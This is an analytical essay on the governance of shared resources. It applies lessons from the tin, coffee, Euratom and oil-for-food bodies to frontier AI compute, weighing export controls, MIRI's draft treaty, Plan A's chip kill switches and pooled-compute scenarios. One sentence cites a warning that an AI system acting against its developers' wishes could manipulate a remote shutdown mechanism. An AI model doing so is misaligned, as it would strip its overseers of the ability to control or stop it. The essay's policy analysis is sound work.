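A default rule changes these results by changing how many people can refuse in practice. Suppose the fifteen members who each object to 5 per cent of requests also each fail to answer 5 per cent of the time, out of overwork or indifference. If every member must sign, only 21 per cent of requests pass. If silence counts as consent after a deadline, 46 per cent pass. In the car park, a rule that issued thirteen of the fifteen permits automatically would leave only two holders able to charge, and the number of cars would rise from 15 to 80.

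Deadlines do less to prevent paralysis when members can easily object. Before Resolution 1409, the oil-for-food committee treated silence as consent, but its deadlines limited how long members had to place a hold, not how long the hold could last. The resolution did more to reduce delays by ending committee review of goods not on the Goods Review List.

The Seabed Authority offers the best comparison, since the same 36 governments on its Council decide on both contracts and mining rules. The default when they fail to agree favours contract applicants and works against the adoption of rules. Applicants keep getting contracts, while the mining rules remain unfinished. The stakes of the two decisions also differ, so the default cannot fully explain the different outcomes.

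Faster decisions can also be worse. In *Constitutions of international organisations*, Polat examined the rules of more than 110 organisations and noted that limits on discussion time can reduce the quality and legitimacy of decisions by cutting short the exchange of information. A default can also be expensive, as it was for the tin members.

### The power to decide what the rules leave open

No treaty covers everything. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who hires a printer to produce a certain number of books. The book sells well and the publisher wants more copies, but the contract does not mention a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print them. They call this a **residual right of control**, the right to make any decision about an asset that a contract has not given to somebody else, and they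 define ownership as having that right.

By that definition Euratom hardly owns its fuel. The original 1957 treaty, reproduced by the European history archive CVCE (1997), lists the specific powers of Euratom's institutions. Under Article 80, for example, the Commission may require a company to deposit surplus special fissile material in a store, but the company can have it back "without delay" on request. The company decides everything the treaty does not mention. This separation of title from residual control helps explain why such sweeping ownership has led to so little abuse.

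In both cases of abuse, the residual rights belonged to a party the founders had not worried about enough. The tin agreement left its manager considerable freedom in forward trading, and the oil-for-food terms let Iraq choose its suppliers without specifying how.

Residual control can do harm even if nobody abuses it. Suppose a reactor costs $6 billion to build and then earns $10 billion after paying for fuel at today's price. A government would build it for the $4 billion gain. But if a monopoly fuel supplier can reopen the terms after the reactor is built, and takes half of the $10 billion, the government loses $1 billion. A government that foresees this will not build the reactor, or will not join the body that controls the fuel.

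Grossman and Hart give a reason to doubt a supplier's promise to behave. They argue that an owner cannot bind itself to intervene only when intervention is useful, because residual rights are the ones that nobody can specify in advance. The detailed treaty rules proposed in 1947 would have narrowed the atomic agency's residual rights, but a country that expected to lose most votes still had to worry about anything the treaty did not cover.

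### Deciding without paying

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, studied private organisations whose managers do not bear most of the gains and losses from their decisions. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. Small firms often protect themselves by having the decision-makers own the business. In large firms, they argued, the people who propose and carry out decisions should not also approve and check them.

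The Tin Council had this division on paper, with the manager trading and the members supervising. The division failed partly because the members would not bear most of the losses either. A price policy with an even chance of earning the members £100 million or losing £150 million loses £25 million on average. But if the members expect to pay only 40 per cent of any loss, roughly the share of the creditors' claims that they eventually paid, it earns them £20 million on average.

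Oil-for-food had more checks, but the governments on its committee lost nothing when a contract was inflated.

A government's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence over decisions, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of making governments pay in proportion to their votes. The **Banzhaf index** measures a member's voting power as its share of all members' swings. A swing is a winning coalition that would lose if a particular member left. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the index in 1965 to show that weighted voting on a county board in New York State was unfair, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*. The Shapley value, which Bates and Lien applied to coffee, depends instead on the order in which members join a coalition. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls the two measures comparable but not equivalent.

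In Euratom's first Council, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. When the treaty called for a weighted vote on a Commission proposal, 12 of the 17 votes were enough. The three large countries could reach 12 by themselves, or two of them could do so with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's vote could never decide the outcome, because the other five countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never total 11. Other weighted votes required both 12 votes and the support of at least four governments, and some matters, such as changing the ownership rules, required unanimity.

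| Member | Share of votes | Power on a Commission proposal | Power on other weighted votes | Power under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany or Italy | 23.5% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| Belgium or the Netherlands | 11.8% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 2.4% | 16.7% |

Under the weighted rule for Commission proposals, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, yet if the six had shared a loss of £170 million in proportion to their votes, it would have paid £10 million. Under unanimity it had as much power as France, but only one of the 64 possible combinations of yes and no votes passed a measure, compared with 14 under the weighted rule. James Coleman used this share of winning combinations to measure a body's power to act.

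These indices treat every coalition as equally likely, and *On the operations of the International Coffee Agreement* (1985) concedes that this assumption is often false. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) examines the European Economic Community, whose Council used the same weights. Luxembourg worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands, and if the three voted as a bloc, its opinion could decide how all five of their votes were cast. Luxembourg was therefore probably stronger in practice than the indices indicate.

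### Cases that do not fit

The theory of too many excluders accounts for the missing seabed rules and the committee's failure to adopt a letter against kickbacks, and it fits the lapse of the coffee quotas. The Seabed Authority's exploration rules are an exception, since they passed by consensus. Euratom is the opposite kind of exception, since the Portuguese mining company waited almost six years for a final answer although no member government was blocking one. Officials caused that delay because they did not want to say no, and changing a voting rule would not have prevented it.

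Residual control and missing liability explain the tin and Iraqi abuses fairly well. The same factors explain why the utilities that use Euratom's fuel are careful with it, because they bear any fall in its value. Coffee is harder to explain, because the Coffee Organization's governing council had wide discretion and shoppers paid for its decisions, yet it never ran up hidden debts or took bribes on the scale of the tin and Iraqi cases. This is possibly because the organization had nothing to pledge or spend, whereas the Tin Council had metal that banks would lend against and the oil-for-food programme had an escrow account full of money. Abuse may need an asset as well as an opportunity, though this explanation was devised after the results were known.

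The tin case suggests that a body can suffer from paralysis and abuse at the same time, and that avoiding one need not mean risking the other. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, distinguish delegation, in which states give authority to an international agent, from pooling, in which they decide collectively and may give up their national vetoes. A body can have a lot of one and little of the other. The tin members delegated trading to a manager but could still block each other's attempts to correct him. The debts would have been smaller with less delegation, and more pooling might have allowed the members to lower the price floor in time.

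### How far eight cases can go

A body may or may not hold each of the four powers, which gives 16 combinations. Accounting for whether the powers are exclusive doubles that to 32, and separating wide from narrow discretion doubles it again to 64. The table has only eight rows, two of them for bodies that never existed and one for a fuel bank that has not faced a dispute.

These are also famous cases, and resource bodies often become famous because they failed. The collapse of the Tin Council led to lawsuits, and the oil-for-food scandal led to an inquiry with access to UN files. An organisation that shared out its resource competently for thirty years would have left much less written material. The table also covers only coffee and tin among the five main commodity agreements. Coggins judges that the tin, cocoa, sugar and rubber agreements had "only modest success at best". Adding the rubber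 agreement would be particularly useful, because it had a buffer stock and its members had limited their liability where lenders could see it.

Each body also suffered shocks that had little to do with its design. The Cold War overwhelmed the 1946 plan. Brazil opened huge tin mines, coffee drinkers changed their tastes, and an invasion ended the oil-for-food programme. Each body has only one history, so there is no way to know how a different set of powers would have coped with the same events. Comparisons within a single case are therefore more informative. Much else changed between the Tin Council's cash crises of 1958 and 1985, but the commodity and the basic scheme were the same.

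In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) measured how fast the output of decisions grew in 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Organisations that gave up more of their national vetoes became more productive in the long run. Delegating more authority to international officials had no such effect by itself. Vetoes are also fairly common. Sommerer and colleagues cite a count of 266 organisations in 2004, of which 35 per cent decided by unanimity or consensus.

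This supports the link between vetoes and paralysis, but it does not show that vetoes cause paralysis. Governments are most likely to insist on a veto where they expect to disagree about something important, and they would find it hard to agree on those subjects under any rule. Counting decisions also does not measure their quality, so an approved contract for overpriced computers would count as output.

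## Who holds the four powers over frontier compute, now and under proposed treaties

Companies own most frontier AI chips and decide who uses them. No global body owns, stores or allocates these chips. The data centres are in a few countries, and the United States blocks some chip sales by refusing export licences. The two most detailed agreements drafted by researchers would leave the chips in private ownership but give the United States and China new ways to stop each other from using them.

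### How much there is and where

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 such chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for a data centre with 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion, excluding the building and electricity. Big technology companies' capital spending was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to an April 2026 CNBC report cited in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*.

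The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that about three-quarters of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. Companies owned roughly 80 per cent of this capacity. The survey covered at most a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough, and new data centres may have changed them since.

Nvidia designs most frontier AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine needed to make them. Any of these companies, or its government, could cut off new supply, although China is developing its own supply chain. None of them could use that position to stop a chip that is already running.

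### Owners, operators and hosts

Cloud companies and AI developers hold title to the chips they buy, and no international body has a claim on those chips like Euratom's claim on nuclear fuel.

Custody belongs to whoever runs the data centre, often the owner. The host government can also reach the chips, as Kazakhstan can reach the IAEA's uranium. Less visibly, it can hold up a project by being slow with a permit or grid connection. Carnegie Endowment finds that the time a data centre waits for electricity affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do.

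Some of the largest compute sites may soon be in countries with little AI industry of their own. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* quotes an unnamed American official who thought the most powerful training facility of 2029 might be in the United Arab Emirates. An American company could own the chips there, and the US government could have licensed their export, but the Emirati government would control the roads, power lines and police.

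Companies allocate compute by renting some of it to customers and dividing the rest among their own teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that frontier AI companies spend perhaps half of their compute budgets on research and training. He suggested a legal limit of 20 per cent, with the rest going to customers. A company that uses 500,000 of its million H100-equivalents for research and training would then have to cut that to 200,000. Such a rule would give a government some power over allocation without requiring it to own or guard the chips.

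### Export licences as a veto

When a chip export requires a licence, the US government can veto the sale by doing nothing. A refusal can hurt a Chinese buyer badly because American companies develop the most capable chips, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) stresses. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and wants the United States to stay ahead, but its description of the chip market is accurate.

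A licensing rule can become a form of allocation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that determined which countries could import advanced chips and how many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how it also covered where buyers could deploy the chips and how they had to secure them. The numerical limits resembled coffee quotas, except that one government set them for other countries. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May.

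Licensing the sale of chips left a gap, because Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. The foreign data centre kept title and custody, and the Chinese company used the chips under a contract. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The American veto now covers some uses of chips as well as their sale. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026).

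Congress may go further. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

China is building its own veto. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or an app. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

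Each government can use licences to delay its rival's next cluster or make it more expensive, but neither can use them to take back chips the other already has or switch off its current cluster.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it can be built safely. By this it means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The institute's draft agreement, written by Scher and colleagues and published in November 2025, restricts training, the process that creates or improves a model, but lets people keep using existing models.

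The limits are numbers of arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |

The draft would set a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that predate the agreement. The main ceiling is already well below current practice. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as that ceiling would allow.

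Owners would keep title. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a facility declared by its government, where inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor what the chips were doing. Large data centres could stay where they were, but smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would then use them remotely. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would need approval for every later transfer.

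The figure of 16 chips is consistent with the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP, but two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore cross the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

Suppose a Brazilian university wants to do a 10²³ FLOP training run on 160 H100s, which would take about a week. Brazil must report the run beforehand and let the agreement's technical body see all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector then visit the data centre to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must sign before training can start. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their answer. Brazil has title and custody and has followed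 every rule, but it has no right to approval.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. The Council would appoint a Director-General to head the technical body, which would run the agreement day to day.

| Decision | Who can bring it about | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run between the two limits | Both inspectors | Either inspector |
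| Emergency tightening of a limit | The Director-General, for 30 days | Either Council member, at the latest when the 30 days end |
| Inspection of a suspected secret site | Both Council members | Either member, including the suspect |
| Remote shutdown of a country's chips | Both Council members | Either member |
| Amendment of the agreement | Both Council members | Either member |
| Attack on a superintelligence project | Any party to the agreement | Nobody inside the agreement |

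Under the default rules, neither a training run nor an inspection of a suspicious building in Nevada or Sichuan goes ahead if the United States and China disagree about it. This favours caution about training but not about inspections. Each country would keep the veto protection that Baruch wanted to take away from violators in 1946.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with national intelligence services, whistleblowers and a "Protective Actions" clause, which would let any party with credible evidence of a superintelligence project sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could block a finding against itself. Council members will have to depend more on intelligence services and force as deadlocks over inspections become more frequent.

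Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but could not vote. Only parties could own or operate large clusters, so a country that stayed out would lose access to new chips, and a country that left would have to give up or destroy its clusters. The two members could admit others to the Council, and each new member would get a veto over the technical body, but the American and Chinese inspectors would still be the ones to approve training runs.

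Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would probably not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest it could follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with IAEA safeguards.

### Plan A's deal between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and called it a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group thinks there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like it will happen.

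Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not listed as a co-author, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to produce a dangerous AI with the rest.

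Companies would keep their chips and continue training models. Each of the two governments would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator above them, and companies would have to publish their training methods so that everyone could check them. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matched the best human experts.

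Plan A lets the stock of chips grow enormously, whereas MIRI's draft allows the Council to limit production. But Plan A also has a ceiling on compute. Countries would hold economic growth to one doubling a year through **cap-and-trade**, in which governments fix a total and trade permits for shares of it. The shares matter because small differences in growth compound. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise ninefold in ten years.

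Plan A does not settle how much power each country ends up with. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors "sort of handwave" over this question. Exporters bargained hardest over the same question in the coffee agreement.

Middle powers (countries with some AI industry or a part of the chip supply chain) would follow the rules in return for access to AI, a share of the wealth, and data centres on their territory. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and regards their inclusion as a nice gesture, on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. This view is hard to reconcile with the plan's dependence on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage and would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees.

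The plan also limits compute according to how private its use would be. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026 or soon after, gives the limits. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stored their conversations with the AI. Another 100 million could offer that guarantee only some of the time, and 100 billion would not offer it at all. If all three limits were reached, about one chip in a million would be fully private. A Plan A author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, so the limit on fully private compute may be negotiable.

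### Data centres in Mongolia and Canada

Under Plan A, both countries would slow AI development while adding chips. If the deal collapsed in 2033, they would have far more compute than when they signed it, and could race to superintelligence in perhaps a month instead of a year. To address this danger, Plan A would make sure that somebody destroys the new chips if the deal fails, which the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

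One option is to build the new data centres within the rival's reach. The United States would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada. If China moved to seize the American site, the staff would presumably destroy the chips before leaving. Kokotajlo thinks such a seizure would be less likely to start a world war than a Chinese missile strike on Virginia.

The 1946 plan would have spread atomic plants across countries so that no host could gain much by seizing the plants on its territory. Plan A instead deliberately separates title from secure custody. The American company would own its chips and run the building, but the US government would have little hope of defending the chips or the building.

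Friedman complains that Plan A treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations instead of as sovereign countries. Kokotajlo answers that other hosts could volunteer in return for money or influence, and that Mongolia might own part of the data centres. These incentives would make it easier to find a host, but part-ownership would weaken the scheme, because a country that owned a fifth of a data centre would have a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

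### Switches that a rival controls

The other way to make new chips vulnerable is to build in a switch. An American chip would work only while it kept receiving codes from China, and a Chinese chip would need codes from the United States.

It also matters whether the chips run or stop by default. Suppose American chips need a new code from China every week. If China sends nothing, they stop within a week, and the United States cannot keep them running by cutting the cable to Beijing. If the chips instead ran until ordered to stop, cutting the cable would protect them. Requiring codes makes the threat more reliable, but it also means a software failure in a Chinese ministry could shut down American data centres.

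MIRI's draft also includes remote shutdown, but its Council would have to agree to it, so the United States could veto a shutdown of its own chips. Under Plan A, China could shut down US chips without anyone else's agreement.

Kokotajlo admits that someone might hack or bypass the switches, so he would also use third-country sites. Secure versions do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues think chips able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop.

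A less drastic design would build rules into the chip and let several parties control changes to them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that monitors how an AI chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The rules could be updated, and the chip could be designed to accept a new rule only with digital signatures from several governments.

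The more signatures a rule change required, the more easily governments could block it. If every keyholder had to sign and one government lost its key, the rules could never be changed again. Keyholders would control the rules, while the owner would keep title and custody and decide what to do within those rules.

If the keyholders could not agree to lower a limit on training computation, the limit would allow steadily more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after four years what had once taken 81 times as much computation. MIRI's draft tries to prevent such gains by banning much of the research that makes training more efficient, which is probably its most intrusive provision.

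### What middle powers could do for themselves

Some proposals focus on the countries that Plan A mostly limits to observing. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, suggests that European and other "bridge powers" pool their compute and build frontier models together. It estimates that their existing and planned capacity would probably be enough to do this within a few years, but that keeping up would require much more investment. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

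Pooled compute is harder to ration than wheat. If five countries each contributed 40,000 H100-equivalents, an equal division would only return each country's own contribution, and none could train a frontier model. To train one, they would have to agree on a single large training run, the model's purpose and who could use it afterwards. They would need a voting rule for these choices from the start, and a country that could withdraw its chips halfway through the run would have a strong veto under any rule.

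*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* describes a bargain in which countries in the chip supply chain would keep selling to American companies in return for access to frontier AI. To stop the United States from cutting them off once it no longer needed them, these countries would get the means to destroy American data centres. This would give the weaker parties the veto, but the United States would have to accept foreign kill switches on its own territory while it was ahead.

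In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. An International AI Agency would align national rules and monitor them. Countries keep their own reactors under the nuclear treaty, so chip owners could presumably keep their chips.

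| Arrangement | Title | Custody | Allocation authority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Mostly companies | Operators, on host states' territory | Owners, through contracts and budgets | Governments, over exports and some foreign use |
| MIRI's draft | Existing owners | Operators, at declared and monitored sites | Owners, within the training limits | Each inspector, over medium-sized training; each Council member, inside the body |
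| Plan A | Companies | Operators, with new sites in third countries | Companies, under national regulators and shared ceilings | The rival power, over all new chips at once |
| Secure Chips Agreement, if it followed the nuclear model | Existing owners | Existing operators | Owners, within national rules | Suppliers, over countries that refuse inspection |
| Oxford blueprint | Depends on the terms of the pool | Sites across the member countries | Members together | Any member that can withdraw its chips |
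| Allied kill switches | American companies | Operators in the United States | American companies | Countries in the chip supply chain |
| Chips with several keyholders | Existing owners | Existing operators | Owners, within the chip's rules | Any group of keyholders large enough to block a rule change |

### Plan A's missing decision procedure

Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but says little about how the two would decide which uses to allow. *Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its main objection and quotes an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills after its release. This would have huge economic value, but safety checks depend on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, and American regulators want to ban it. The American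 president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

Plan A expects bans on practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)". The critic points out that governments already bargain by clout and sign agreements to get something more predictable. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce outcomes that raw power would not. A leader in Beijing or Washington would want to know how the two sides would settle a dispute before giving a rival the power to cripple their country's economy.

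The critic also doubts that the gap would be easy to fill. Two equal members have nobody to break a tie, and neither country would want to give outsiders the deciding vote.

A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen well. He invited the critic to propose something better and said the team might work on it later. He argued that even without a procedure, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on an uncontrolled race. The critic answered that leaders might refuse the deal because they would compare a vague danger from AI with a very definite one from their main rival's switch.

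The threat of destruction cannot settle most disputes, since a government can use it only against the whole stock of new chips. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage, because he wants destruction to cause such large losses that nobody would threaten it over a tariff. He expects smaller worries, such as continual learning, to be handled through the usual diplomatic pressure.

That cost could also make the threat less believable. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours raised the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that a country might not punish a violation if doing so would wreck its own economy. Kokotajlo conceded that if other countries were only moderately frightened, the United States could bet that they wouldn't carry out the threat and go ahead to superintelligence. The critic worries instead that if China depended less on AI chips, it might gain from destroying everybody's,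 and could do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence can rely on radar to detect incoming missiles, but experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous at all.

Under Plan A's unstated default rule, the developer's own government decides, and the work continues until another government makes it too expensive. Under MIRI's draft, a training run that needs approval cannot begin until both governments approve it. The draft shows that two rivals could write down a procedure, but this one lets either stop the other's research for any reason.

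A temporary hold would be a compromise. In the continual learning case, the United States could suspend the disputed work in both countries for, say, 60 days while experts from each examined it. The work would then resume unless both governments agreed to a ban. The United States would get time and evidence without a permanent veto, and China would know when the delay would end. Repeat holds would need a limit, or a government could renew its objection every 60 days. If the United States was still frightened after the hold, it would have to return to diplomacy and the switch, so the critic is right that no procedure can remove the final contest of power. But the case for leaving the procedure until later is weak, because a simple one could prevent some disputes from getting that far, and governments are unlikely to hand over the switches without it.

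## Which combination would concentrate most power over compute

Suppose ten countries set up a body to govern 10 million H100-equivalents, with a million at one site in each country. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google held about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the pool would be about half of what existed at the time of that estimate. The body decides by simple majority, so six countries can pass a decision and five can block one.

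The table compares six sets of powers that the founders could give this body. Companies keep any power the body lacks, except that under dispersed custody the ten host governments hold the chips for the body.

| Powers of the body | Fewest who could use the whole pool for themselves | Fewest who could stop everyone else | How soon others would notice | Whether others could take the chips back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
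| Title only | Ten site operators | The same ten | When customers lose service | Only if the operators obey a court |
| Dispersed custody only | Ten host governments | The same ten | When customers lose service | Only by force or bargaining |
| Allocation only | Six countries, if operators obey | Six, if operators obey | When the body reassigns chips | Yes, if operators ignore the body |
| Veto only | Nobody | Six, if operators obey | At the first refusal | The owners never lost them |
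| Allocation and a remote off switch | Six countries, if operators obey | Six, or anyone who steals the switch's keys | At once for a shutdown, later for a secret use | Hosts could unplug chips but not run them |
| All four powers, with exclusivity | Six countries, or the body's managers if nobody checks them | Six | Perhaps not for months | Only if host governments seize the sites |

Under title or custody alone, taking the whole pool requires ten parties, but any one of them could take a tenth. The veto is stronger than its row in the table suggests, because six countries could come close to allocating the pool by refusing every applicant except one friendly company. They would still need that company to share their aims.

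Shutting down the pool may also take fewer than six countries. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could manipulate a remote shutdown mechanism. Anyone who stole the keys could shut down the pool without a vote.

### If six countries try to take everything

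Suppose six of the countries vote to give themselves the whole pool, and the other four refuse to cooperate. Unless the body has exclusivity, there are another 10 million chips outside the pool.

| Powers of the body | Chips working for the six | Chips working for everyone else | Share held by the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation only | 6 million | 14 million | 30% |
| Allocation and an off switch | 6 million | 10 million | 37.5% |
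| All four powers with exclusivity, but no off switch | 6 million | 4 million | 60% |
| Allocation, an off switch and exclusivity | 6 million | None | 100% |

In the first row, the four countries ignore the vote and keep running their own sites. In the second, the six switch those sites off. In the third, the body's staff run every site, so the four have to send soldiers to seize them, but the chips they capture still work. The 1946 atomic plan carried the same danger. If the chips had an off switch, the soldiers would capture machines that don't work, so a body with a switch and no guards could be better protected against seizure than one with custody of everything.

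Combining allocation with practical control of the machines therefore concentrates the most power inside the pool. In the world as a whole, exclusivity matters more in this example, because it removes the 10 million chips that everyone else could use instead. Exclusivity would also become more valuable over time, because new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the stock outside the pool grew to 40 million chips while the six countries' stock stayed at 6 million, their share in the second row would fall to 13 per cent.

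Adding or removing title changes none of these numbers. This is partly because title is defined narrowly here, but the market for compute also suggests that title alone adds little power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably more than any other AI developer. Its cloud partners own virtually all of them. Those partners could presumably cut OpenAI off if its contracts allowed, but they also run the data centres, so their leverage comes from custody at least as much as from title.

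Title to chips is more useful to an international body if nobody else may own them, because every user then has to get chips from that body. But Euratom has exclusive title to civil special fissile material and gains little power from this, because its treaty gives companies that hold the material an unlimited right to use it. An exclusive owner of compute would also need to be free to refuse leases, which amounts to allocation authority.

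Ten equal sites would be much more dispersed than compute is now. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the total. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that the scenario leaves out the obvious possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act. One government could then have allocation authority and custody over most of the world's frontier compute without any treaty.

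### What a tenth of the pool could do in 90 days

The most likely misuse is probably smaller than seizing everything. For example, one host could secretly divert its million chips for 90 days. A million chips is slightly less than the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training software uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the calculation is:

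1,000,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations

Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took almost 10²⁷ operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The diverted chips could therefore do two to three times as much computation as a current frontier training run.

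| Chips diverted | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 289 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 million | 29 days | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 million | 3 days | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

The same million chips would pass 10²⁴ operations, the main training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in about 42 minutes.

The assumed speed is conservative. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. A training run that used 8-bit arithmetic throughout could do nearly twice as many operations.

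Computation alone does not produce a frontier model. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments and other research, and less for final training runs. A host government without that experience might waste its 90 days, unless it had stolen a good training method or an existing model. A ten-site pool would also be hard to run as one machine. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered chips has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Better links between large data centres could raise that figure, and separate copies of a finished model can run at separate sites without much trouble.

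The 90 days are also irrelevant to somebody who already has a dangerous model. They could use the diverted chips on the first day to run thousands of copies of it for hacking or surveillance.

### Remote use and copied models

The IAEA's fuel bank needs about three months' notice to deliver uranium, which it ships by train. An international compute body could reassign a million chips by issuing new passwords, even to a user on another continent. Allocation authority gives more power over chips than over uranium because nothing has to be moved. Custody gives less power to a host that lacks the passwords, although the host can still shut off the electricity.

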